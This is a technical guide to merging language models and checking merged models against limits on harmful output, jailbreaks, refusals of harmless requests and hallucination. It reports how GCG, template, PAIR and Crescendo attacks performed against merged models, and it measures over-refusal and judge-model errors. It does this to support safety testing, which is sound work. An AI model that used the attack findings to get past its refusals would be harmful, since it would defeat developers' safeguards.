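| % | Llama 3: no hallucination | Safe answers | Harmless prompts answered | Mistral: no hallucination | Safe answers | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Trained for honesty | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Trained for harmlessness | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
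| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Plain averaging | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| Breadcrumbs | 59.3 | 91.6 | 44.9 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| TSVM | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| RESM | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other, but their harmlessness score averages safety on harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones. Honesty training made both models safer on harmful requests and less willing to answer harmless ones. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score by three points, but Llama's fell by less than the equivalent of one prompt out of 500. A developer who sets separate limits on harmful compliance and over-refusal would see that honesty training threatens only the over-refusal limit.

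The paper ranks methods by their average relative gain over the starting model across the three qualities. On Llama, the DELLA-TIES merge ranked above Hummer, with a gain of 11.1% compared with 10.2%, because it answered 70% of the harmless prompts. But DELLA-TIES lowered helpfulness and reduced the share of safe answers from 91.2% to 88.0%, while Hummer improved every score.

The ranking changes under a hard constraint that no score may fall below the starting model's. On Llama, five of the thirteen merges pass, as do all three data mixtures. RESM is one of the merges that fail, because its score for safe answers fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. On Mistral, no merge or data mixture passes, because all of them hallucinated more than the starting model. The mixtures lost only 0.1 to 0.2 points, however, and all three scored better than the best merge.

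In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues compared training the models in three stages with merging models trained separately on the same data. Mistral's honesty score fell from 62.2% to 57.4% after training in stages, and the merged models scored between 52.4% and 61.0%.

The evidence therefore shows no clear honesty advantage for merging, which did better than mixing on Llama and worse on Mistral. Merging still has practical advantages, because the developer can change the balance without a new training run and doesn't need the training data.

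### How RESM works

RESM had the highest average gain on both models. For each layer it writes a source model's change in weights, Δ, as a sum of simple patterns, a step called singular value decomposition:

Δ = s₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one direction v in the layer's input and pushes the output in one direction u. The singular value s sets how hard it pushes. The terms run from strongest to weakest, so keeping the first k preserves as much of the change as k terms can. RESM then proceeds as follows:

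1. Subtract the starting model's weights from each source's weights to get Δ.
2. Give each source a share α of the layer. In every row of Δ, keep only entries whose size exceeds the row's mean size by three standard deviations, then add up the sizes of the remaining entries. If three sources have totals of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
3. Choose the number of terms to keep, k = d·(0.2 + 0.6·Ω), where d is the width of the layer and Ω is the share of changes smaller than 0.1. A layer of width 1,000 keeps 740 terms if Ω is 0.9 and 500 if Ω is 0.5.
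4. Adjust the u and v directions so that different sources' directions are at right angles, multiply each source's singular values by its α, keep the first k terms and add them all to the starting model.

Both choices have problems as printed. According to the appendix, sources with larger outliers get smaller shares, but the formula gives them larger ones, so a source with an unusually long task vector could still dominate. The threshold in step 3 is also far larger than ordinary fine-tuning changes, which Yu and colleagues found were mostly below 0.002. Ω would then be close to 1 in every layer, and RESM would keep about 80% of the terms everywhere instead of adapting to each layer. Even so, leaving out either the outlier shares or the rank rule lowered the average gain on Llama from 15.0% to between 13.6% and 13.7%.

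According to its abstract, RESM outperforms other merges by 1% to 3% and data mixing by 2% to 5%. In the main experiment, its average gain exceeded TSVM's by 2.0 points on Llama and 0.9 on Mistral, and Hummer's by 4.8 points on Llama and 1.8 on Mistral. More than three quarters of the Llama gain came from the harmlessness average, which rose because the model answered more harmless prompts. That is an improvement for a developer with an over-refusal limit, but it has little to do with factuality.

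The honesty score comes from a single test, HaluEval-Wild, in which GPT-4 judges whether the replies to 500 prompts contain hallucinations. The standard error with 500 prompts is about two points, which is larger than most differences between merges. The test also doesn't count correct answers or refusals. A refusal asserts nothing and so presumably passes, so some of the gain from honesty training may come from the same added caution that made the models refuse harmless prompts. The honesty score covers one of the three factuality requirements, and only if someone also checks that the model still answers.

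### Confidence after a merge

Calibration is the best-measured part of factuality in merged text models. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (group size / all answers)·|accuracy − confidence|

If a model gives 80 answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other 20 with 50% confidence and gets half right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24.

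*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* found that chat training badly damages calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 3 models' average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% with hardly any change in accuracy. Merging a chat model back towards its pretrained version reversed part of the damage. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B at points along the line between the two versions.

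| Coefficient of the chat version | MMLU-Pro correct | ECE on MMLU-Pro | Instructions followed | ToxiGen, higher is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.40 | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The merge at 0.9 scores slightly higher on knowledge than the chat version, follows instructions almost as well and has about a fifth less calibration error. But it loses 28 points on ToxiGen, so any reasonable limit on toxicity would rule it out. Merging at 0.9 helped Llama 3.1 8B more, cutting its ECE on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 0.198 to 0.074 with no loss of accuracy. The paper did not test that merge for toxicity.

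Temperature scaling is a safer option for a developer who needs better confidence estimates. It uses labelled examples to rescale a model's confidence without changing its weights, so it can't weaken refusals, but it also can't improve accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) instead trains a model to judge its own confidence and uses the merge as a baseline.

None of this guarantees that the model will say "I don't know". The calibration tests are based on the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answer options. A system can use those probabilities to filter out doubtful answers, but without that filter a chat model may still answer confidently.

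### A medical expert meets a general chat model

Medicine offers a concrete example of the difference between knowledge and caution. In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B Instruct further on 3 billion tokens of medical research papers, then merged the result in equal parts with the original chat model.

| | Medical exam accuracy, ten tests | PubMedQA | ECE, mean of seven languages other than English |
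|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 51.2% | 72.2% | 17.2 points |
| BioMistral | 50.3% | 37.6% | 15.2 points |
| SLERP merge | 55.4% | 68.1% | 15.5 points |
| DARE merge | 54.6% | 70.0% | 17.1 points |
| TIES merge | 51.1% | 44.3% | 17.4 points |

The expert beat the chat model on eight of the ten tests but did far worse on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. PubMedQA tests how well a model uses a supplied text, and the expert's extra medical knowledge did not prevent the drop. Merging with SLERP or DARE recovered most of the loss, while merging with TIES recovered little.

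Labrak and colleagues write that merging tends to worsen calibration. Their merged models were generally less well calibrated than BioMistral, but the SLERP merge was better calibrated than the chat model in all seven languages, and the other two merges were about level with the chat model. On the health questions in TruthfulQA, BioMistral did best overall, ahead of the DARE merge. Telling the models that the test was about truthfulness raised their scores considerably, so testing a factuality limit with such a prompt would overstate how truthful the model is with ordinary users.

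The exams couldn't measure whether merging made the models less cautious, because Labrak and colleagues allowed them to output only the letters of the answer options. No model could decline, ask for a missing detail or invent a dose. A merge could therefore gain four points on these exams while becoming more likely to guess about a patient's medication. OpenBioLLM's low safety score in Hammoud and colleagues' tests makes it plausible that medical training can make a model less cautious, though refusing harmful requests is different from admitting ignorance.

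### Merged models that read images

The strongest evidence that merging itself increases hallucination comes from models that describe images. In *MergeHEIR*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) started with three such models: Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3.5-8B. From each, they trained four experts, specialising in charts, geometry, reading text in images, and general questions about pictures. They merged the experts with eight methods: task arithmetic, TIES, DELLA, Breadcrumbs, Model Stock, Iso-C, WUDI-Merging and OptMerge.

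The main measure is the AMBER hallucination rate, the share of image descriptions that mention something the image doesn't contain. For both Qwen models, all eight merges had higher rates than the average of their four experts. Rates ranged from 41.0% (WUDI-Merging) to 59.6% (DELLA) on the smaller model and from 23.2% (TIES) to 27.3% (Iso-C) on the larger one.

| | Experts, average | Merges, average | Merges after MergeHEIR | Skill score before / after MergeHEIR |
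|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.5% | 54.4% | 22.2% | 60.9 / 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.8% | 25.4% | 21.1% | 64.2 / 63.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | – | 67.4% | 62.8% | 55.1 / 54.8 |

A limit relative to the experts' average would have rejected all sixteen Qwen merges. This doesn't prove that any merge was worse than its worst expert, because the comparison is with an average.

Li, Fang and colleagues place the cause in the language half of the model. The experts all share one frozen vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, so merging can't have changed what the model receives from the image. Each expert learned its own way of passing that information through its language layers. Merging mixes these ways, so the image has less influence on the next word, and the model relies instead on which objects usually appear together, such as a fork beside a plate. This explanation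 fits the results, but they offer it as an interpretation, and no experiment isolates it.

The remedy is a short round of training after the merge, on 10,000 pairs of answers in which one is faithful to the image and the other isn't. Training of this kind can damage the merged skills, so MergeHEIR restricts which changes it may make:

1. Run 500 examples of each expert task through the merged model and collect every layer's inputs in a matrix H.
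2. Find the input directions that these examples hardly use. MergeHEIR keeps those whose strength, measured by the eigenvalues of H·Hᵀ, is below 0.0005 of the largest.
3. After every five training steps, remove the part of the accumulated change that acts on any other direction.

For example, if the expert tasks only use the input direction (1, 0), a change of (2, 3) to a neuron's weights becomes (0, 3). The neuron's output on (1, 0) stays the same, while its output on (0, 1) can still improve. This protects the directions that carry skills, much as SubSafe-Merge protects those that carry refusals.

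Hallucination fell in all 24 combinations of model and merge method. Without the restriction, the same training lowered hallucination about as much but reduced skill by a further 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.3 on InternVL. The improvement on InternVL was small, and its merges still hallucinated in more than 60% of descriptions.

Part of the fall in errors on the smallest model may come from shorter descriptions. For the task arithmetic merge, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 8.5% to 4.7%, while the share of descriptions with at least one such error fell from 59.2% to 20.9%. If errors are independent across objects, those figures imply about ten objects per description before the remedy and five after it. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, where length can't matter, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.8%. So the model did get better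 at using the image, but by less than the fall from 59.2% to 20.9% suggests.

The original problem is to reduce hallucination, with preserving skills as a constraint. A developer with a fixed limit on hallucination instead wants to preserve skills while staying under that limit. They could train until the hallucination rate falls below the limit, then check the skills. Refusals need checking too, because the protected directions came only from expert tasks. Adding harmful requests to the examples in step 1 might also protect refusals, but Li, Fang and colleagues did not try it.

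Among text-only models, the closest equivalent is one that answers from a supplied document. Its language layers also have to balance the evidence in the document against what usually comes next, and merging could disturb that balance in the same way. BioMistral's trouble with PubMedQA isn't evidence of this, because it arose before any merging. The mechanism doesn't apply to questions the model must answer from memory.

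### What to measure in a merged text model

Few studies have directly measured factuality in merged text models. Hitit and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, and Labrak and colleagues ran its health questions. No published study appears to compare merged models with their source models on SimpleQA, or on how often they decline questions they can't answer, so developers have to measure both themselves.

| Behaviour | Test | Limit | How a bad merge could pass |
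|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the answer | Short open questions, general and in the expert's subject | Minimum share correct | By guessing, if the test offers answer options |
| Admitting ignorance | The same questions, plus some with no answer or a missing detail | Maximum share wrong, out of all questions | By declining everything |
| Staying faithful to a source | Summaries of supplied documents and questions about them | Maximum share of replies with an unsupported claim | By writing less |

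The first two limits need to be used together, and the limit on unsupported claims needs to be paired with a minimum amount of content covered. For a merged medical model, the second row matters most, and the test should use questions that leave out the patient's age, weight or other drugs. If developers record right, wrong and declined answers separately, they can compute any of the three hallucination rates later.

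*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for merged Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These scores measure whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, not whether the answer is true. The paper's best merges improved on most of the faithfulness measures and fell below the base model on one.

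## Testing whether the merged model meets its limits

A merge that met every limit during the search has passed only on the prompts used in that search. Before release, the developer must still check whether the merge withstands attacks, whether the judge labelled its answers correctly, and whether it passed by luck. The developer should test exactly the model that users will get, with the same weights, chat template, system prompt and sampling settings.

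### Fixed prompts and attacks

*When Skills Meet Safety*, the paper behind SkillSafe-Bench, tested 120 merges with fixed prompts. It also ran attacks on a smaller group of merges, using a random 50 of the 400 harmful requests. One attack, GCG, uses each model's gradients to search for a prompt that works against that model. Another tries six public jailbreak templates and keeps the answer that looks least like a refusal. The next table shows results for the unmerged chat models and their merges with a mathematics source. Ranges cover merges with different coefficients.

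| Attack success rate | Fixed prompts | GCG | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, unmerged | 24% | 48% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics merges | 10–24% | 28–38% | 66–76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmerged | 20% | 22% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics merges | 4–8% | 6–12% | 22–24% |
| Mistral 7B, unmerged | 50% | 50% | – |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics merges | 54–64% | 54–58% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, unmerged | 8% | 20% | 54% |
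| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics merge | 14% | 10% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini, unmerged | 12% | 28% | 16% |
| Phi-4-mini, mathematics merge | 14% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B, unmerged | 2% | 0% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics merge | 2% | 4% | 60% |

With fixed prompts and a coefficient of 0.6, the Qwen 7B and Llama merges complied with similar shares of the 50 requests, 10% and 6%. The templates succeeded on about three times as many requests for Qwen as for Llama. Gemma had the lowest compliance rate with fixed prompts, but the templates succeeded against it 60% of the time.

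The unmerged Qwen 7B and Gemma models were just as easy to break with templates, so merging did not cause this weakness. These merges would therefore meet a limit set relative to the unmerged model but fail any reasonable absolute limit. Repairing the uncensored Qwen merge with SubSafe-Merge brought it back to the chat model's rate on fixed prompts, but the templates still succeeded 76% of the time.

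The template attack is less adaptive than the paper's argument suggests. On one Qwen merge, a single template succeeded on 74% of requests, compared with 70% for the best-of-six procedure, and a second template reached 62%. A developer could therefore have found the problem by adding a few known templates to the fixed test, which takes minutes. GCG, by contrast, took about 3.5 minutes per request on one graphics card, so testing one merge on 200 requests would take nearly 12 hours.

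Testing with a single attack is not enough, though. GCG had little effect on the Gemma merge but more effect on Phi-4-mini than the templates did. An attack can also succeed less often than a plain request. One uncensored Qwen merge complied with 66% of the fixed prompts and 58% of the GCG prompts. Two more attacks had lower success rates, partly because the paper used small attacking models for them. These were PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request, and Crescendo, which spreads the request over several turns. A developer with a limit on jailbreaks should count a request as a failure if any attempt succeeds, including the plain one.

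Fifty requests give only rough rates. GCG succeeded on 14 of 50 requests (28%) for one Qwen merge, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 42%. The rise from 54% to 70% for Qwen2.5 14B after merging is a difference of eight requests and could be chance. The gap between the Qwen 7B and Llama merges under the templates is too large to be chance, since it is at least 42 points with a standard error of about nine.

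Comparing answers to the same requests before and after an attack gives a sharper test. On the Qwen merge with a coefficient of 0.6, GCG turned eight safe answers into harmful ones and no harmful answers into safe ones. If the attack made no difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and all eight would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. The same method works for any limit that compares a merge with its unmerged model.

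*When Skills Meet Safety* departed from a rule it had set in advance, which was to report a general gap between fixed prompts and attacks only if the gap averaged more than 15 points. The gap averaged 20 points for the unmerged Qwen 7B model and its mathematics merges, 3 for the Llama equivalents and about 1 for Mistral. The paper therefore changed its main claim, and disclosed the change. It now claims that safety on fixed prompts does not predict safety under attack. This claim rests on six chat models, too few to rule out a weak relationship, but the Gemma result alone shows that a low rate on fixed prompts can't replace an attack test.

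### Judges and their errors

All these rates depend on judge models. SkillSafe-Bench counts an answer as harmful only if both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 flag it. The paper's authors labelled 100 answers by hand and agreed with this rule on 84 of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

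The reported κ of 0.66 implies chance agreement of about 53%, since (0.84 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) = 0.66. The HarmBench classifier did better alone, with a κ of 0.78, and Llama Guard did worse, with 0.42.

Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms but misses more harmful answers. The rule is reasonable for comparing models but risky for approving one. If a judge never raised a false alarm but missed a quarter of harmful answers, a merge that complies with 6.6% of requests would measure just under 5%. For a release test, it is safer to have a person review every answer that either judge flags. This could mean a lot of reading, because Llama Guard alone gave rates 10 to 40 points higher than the joint rule.

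*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for judges under attack. It compares four judges, including both SkillSafe-Bench judges, with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better. When three judges were all wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too, so a panel of judges can agree and still be mistaken.

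These cases were unusually hard, however, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and probably explains why the HarmBench classifier looks so much better in the 100-answer audit. Because of this selection, the human labels can be used to find false alarms but provide little information about how many harmful answers judges miss, which is what a developer with a limit on harm most needs to know.

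False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one in 200 harmless answers and an attack generates 1,000 answers to each request, the judge will flag at least one answer for 99% of the requests, even if every answer is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the attack that appeared strongest could turn out to be the weakest after correcting for false alarms.

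A small set of human labels can correct a judge's average error. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge flags 3% of 400 answers. People check a random 100 of them and find five harmful, while the judge flags three of the same 100. The corrected rate is 3% + (5% − 3%) = 5%. Arawjo found that this correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement, uncorrected scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was almost perfect.

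If the judge and the people disagreed on four of those 100 answers, the correction has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is a lot when the limit is 5%. For the final test, it may be simpler to have people read every answer. At one answer a minute, 400 answers take less than seven hours.

### From a measured rate to a bound

Even with perfect labels, the measured rate can be within the limit when the true rate, over all requests of the kind tested, is above it. If the limit on harmful answers is 5% and the merged model gives harmful answers to 20 of 400 test requests, the measured rate is exactly 5%, but the true rate could easily be 6% or 7%.

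An upper confidence bound allows for this. If x of n answers are harmful, the exact one-sided bound u at 95% confidence is the rate at which x or fewer harmful answers would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n,k)·uᵏ·(1−u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. For 20 in 400, u is about 7.2%. The merge passes only if u is at or below the limit. The bound u comes from the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies to harmful output.

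With no failures, the formula reduces to (1−u)ⁿ = 0.05. If a merge's true failure rate is 5%, the chance of no failures is 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% on 59 prompts and 5.1% on 58, so 59 prompts without a failure are just enough for a 5% limit. With 400 prompts, the merge may fail up to 12 times, because at a true rate of 5% the chance of 12 or fewer failures is 3.6% and the chance of 13 or fewer is 6.1%.

| Prompts | Failures allowed for a 5% limit | Highest passing rate | Chance that a merge with a true rate of 2% passes |
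|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Cannot pass | – | 0% |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 1.1% | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 2.2% | 70% |
| 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | over 99% |

A small test protects users as well as a large one, but it rejects many good merges. The last column shows what the developer gains from more prompts. The first row applies to the attack tests in SkillSafe-Bench. Even if none of 50 attacks succeeded, the bound would be 5.8%. The best result for any Llama merge under GCG was 3 successful attacks in 50, which gives a bound of 14.8%.

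Stricter limits require many more test prompts. Showing that the model meets a 1% limit takes 299 prompts without a failure, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. Limits on single categories are harder to test because each category has fewer prompts. With 40 prompts and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2%. The developer then has to write more prompts or accept a looser limit on that category.

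The usual margin of error assumes a bell curve and doesn't work here. With no failures in 50 prompts, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if the merge could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals are unreliable on small tests and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Those are good for reporting results, but the exact bound is better for enforcing a limit because its error rate never exceeds the stated 5%. Under a one-sided Wilson bound, a merge would pass after 52 prompts without a failure, and a merge with a true failure rate of 5% would pass that test 6.9% of the time.

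All these counts assume one answer to each of n separate prompts. Ten answers to each of 40 prompts don't count as 400 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Repeated answers do help catch harmful answers that a single try would miss, since a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Nazeri and colleagues sampled many answers to one prompt and saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting for how random the answers are), but four at 1.0. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, a user who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The limit therefore has to state the temperature and the number of attempts.

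Nazeri and colleagues also developed a way to show that a model is more harmful than its samples suggest. Their algorithm steers the model towards harmful answers, then adds up the probability that the unsteered model would give each one. If it finds three different harmful answers with probabilities of 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.3%, the unsteered model responds harmfully to that prompt at least 1.2% of the time. This can prove that a merged model breaks a limit on that prompt, but not that it meets one, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

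### Selection error

The 5% error rate holds for one merge tested once. Suppose a developer tests 20 merges whose true rates are exactly at the limit, so each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Merges with similar coefficients tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this figure by an unknown amount. Picking the most helpful merge that passed may increase the risk of choosing one that doesn't meet the limit, if the merges with the weakest refusals are also the most helpful.

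Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues measured this error in a related problem in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022). They removed parts of BERT, a small language model, to make it faster while limiting the loss of accuracy, and chose among 6,480 settings. When they chose the fastest setting that appeared to meet the limit, it broke the limit on new data more often than the 10% they allowed. This still happened when each setting had to pass its own statistical test, because the tests didn't account for the number of settings tried.

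The simplest remedy is to test only the chosen merge, once, on prompts that played no part in the search. The 5% then holds no matter how many merges the search included. But if that merge fails and the developer tests others on the same prompts, the selection error returns.

### Testing several candidates

*Learn then Test* allows for several candidates in the final test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, designed it for adjusting a trained model's settings, but it works for any fixed list of merges:

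1. List the candidate merges before looking at the test data.
2. For each merge and each limit, compute a p-value, the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Give each merge the largest of its p-values.
4. Approve merges by a rule that keeps the chance of approving any bad merge at or below 5%.
5. Choose the most helpful of the approved merges. If there are none, choose nothing.

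Because of step 3, adding limits doesn't require a stricter test of each one. A merge that breaks the jailbreak limit can pass only if its jailbreak count is low by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other tests too can only reduce that chance.

The simplest rule for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 merges, each merge needs a p-value of 0.25% or less, so the number of failures allowed in 400 prompts drops from 12 to 8. The correction works even though all the merges answer the same prompts, but it becomes very strict when there are many candidates.

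Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing the 5%. The developer decides on an order in advance, tests each merge at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad merge only if the first bad merge in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order matters a great deal, because if the first merge fails, even by chance, the developer tests no others.

Pareto Testing, from Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, uses the search data to choose the order in which to test merges. The developer finds the Pareto front, sorts the merges on it from most to least likely to meet every limit, and then tests them in that order on new data. The developer could start with a front from MOBO-Merge.

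In the following made-up example, a developer has four limits and tests each at 95% confidence:

- harmful answers to plain requests: at most 5%, so up to 12 failures in 400
- successful jailbreaks: at most 20%, so up to 30 in 200
- harmless requests refused: at most 10%, so up to 29 in 400
- factual questions answered wrongly: at most 20% of all questions, so up to 66 in 400

The search has produced five merges, already in order.

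| Merge | Helpfulness | Harmful answers (12 allowed) | Jailbreaks (30) | Refusals (29) | Wrong answers (66) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 58 | 5 | 18 | 24 | 50 | Approved |
| H | 62 | 8 | 22 | 20 | 55 | Approved |
| J | 65 | 11 | 27 | 17 | 58 | Approved |
| K | 67 | 14 | 25 | 15 | 60 | Fails, test stops |
| L | 70 | 10 | 29 | 14 | 61 | Not considered |

Merge K gave harmful answers to 3.5% of requests, which is below the limit. But a merge with a true rate of 5% would do that well 9.9% of the time, so the evidence isn't strong enough to approve K. The developer releases J, the most helpful of the three approved merges. L met all four counts, but approving it after K failed would break the rule that keeps the error at 5%. With the Bonferroni correction, each merge would need a p-value of 1% or less, which allows only 10 harmful answers. J would fail, and the developer would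 have to release H instead.

A further refinement saves work during the search. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization*, point out that much of a Pareto front is useless for the final test. Some settings have no chance of passing, and others are far safer than necessary and so less useful. They direct the search to a narrow band around the highest measured rate that can still pass, which they first estimate as

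L − √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

where L is the limit, δ is the allowed error and m is the number of test samples. With a 5% limit, a 10% allowed error and 5,000 samples, this gives 3.5%. In one of their experiments, 50 trial settings chosen this way did about as well as a grid of more than 6,000.

That formula is unusable with the few hundred prompts typical of a safety test. For 400 prompts, it gives a maximum failure rate of −0.4%, which no merge could achieve. The exact calculation allows 14 failures, or 3.5%, at the same 10% chance of error. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use a tighter inequality in practice, and Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact binomial calculation when each result is simply right or wrong. Developers testing merges should also use the exact calculation for such results.

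The experiments on these methods covered image recognition, medical spending, fairness and pruning, but not merging. The error guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidates were produced, but the experiments don't show how often the methods would find a useful merge. If refusals drop sharply with a small change in a coefficient, the narrow band may contain very few merges.

### What the guarantees leave out

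The guarantees assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the limit is about. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (Rozenfeld and Laufer Goldshtein, 2026) states a slightly weaker condition for related methods, that the order of the data carries no information. Benchmarks rarely satisfy either condition. HarmBench's requests, for example, were written to cover a list of harms rather than sampled from users. A 5% bound from such a test applies only to requests like the ones in it, and real users may ask for harmful things more or less cleverly, in other languages, or about subjects the benchmark omits.

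New attacks are a worse problem, because attackers choose their prompts to make the model fail. GCG attacks on the Gemma merge succeeded 4% of the time, but template attacks succeeded 60% of the time. A larger GCG test would have narrowed the uncertainty around the 4% figure without revealing the weakness to templates. The bound holds only for the attacks tested, at the level of effort the developer put into them.

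The bound also applies only to the rate at which the judge labels answers harmful, not to the rate of actual harm. If the judge misses harmful answers, adding prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the misses. Developers sometimes add prompts when the bound is disappointing, but they would learn more by spending the same time reading answers.

### A release check

A developer can put all of this into one table and fill in every column except the last two before the final test. The table for merge J follows.

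| Constraint | Test set | Sample size | Bound at 95% confidence | Judge | Failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, at most 5% | New harmful requests, asked plainly | 400 | Passes with up to 12 failures | People read every answer | 11 | Pass |
| Successful jailbreaks, at most 20% | New harmful requests, each asked plainly, with templates and with an adaptive attack | 200 | Up to 30 | Two judge models; people read anything either one flags, and a random sample of the rest | 27 | Pass |
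| Harmless requests refused, at most 10% | Everyday requests and harmless ones that sound alarming | 400 | Up to 29 | Judge model, corrected with human labels | 17 | Pass |
| Questions answered wrongly, at most 20% of all questions | Short factual questions, general and in the expert's subject | 400 | Up to 66 | Comparison with reference answers; people settle unclear cases | 58 | Pass |

The developer releases the merge only if every row passes. A limit on a single category gets its own row, with enough prompts to test it. The limit on wrong answers needs a second row for the minimum share of correct answers. If a judge model's labels need correcting, the developer has to account for the uncertainty of the correction before deciding, because the simple failure count assumes the labels are correct.

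Some changes after release call for a new test:

- quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory
- another merge or any further fine-tuning, even on harmless data
- a new system prompt, chat template or temperature
- a new kind of attack that works on similar models
- new users, such as people who write in another language or work in another field

If the judge turns out to be unreliable, the developer can relabel the stored answers without running the model again.

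If a developer changes a merge because of its test results, those prompts have become part of the search, and the next version needs new ones. Even with new prompts, each attempt adds another chance of approving a bad merge. If the developer expects to need up to five attempts, testing each at 99% confidence keeps the total chance of approving a bad merge to at most 5%. With 400 prompts and a 5% limit on failures, a merge can then fail on at most 10 prompts, instead of the 12 allowed at 95% confidence.

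## What to do when no merge meets every limit

A search can end with every merge breaking at least one limit. The developer may have tried too few merges, or the limits may conflict. A source model may be too weak, the base model may already fail, or the test may be too small to show a pass. Finding the cause first helps the developer avoid fixes that won't work, such as a finer search when the base model is bad or more training when the test is too small.

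### Finding the cause

| Cause | Sign | Cheapest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that conflict | Some merge meets each limit, but none meets them all | Drop one limit at a time from the existing results |
| Weak source | The source meant to supply a behaviour misses that limit itself | Compare each source's own scores with the limits |
| Base that already fails | The unmerged base breaks the same limit | Run the final tests on the base |
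| Test too small | The measured rates meet the limits but the upper bounds don't | Retest the closest merge on a larger set of new prompts |
| Too few candidates | The nearest misses have untested coefficients between them | Test a few merges there |

To find out which limits are binding, the developer needs only a spreadsheet of the merges' scores and can drop one limit at a time. If some merge then meets all the remaining limits, the dropped limit is binding. If no merge passes whichever limit is dropped, the developer can try dropping pairs.

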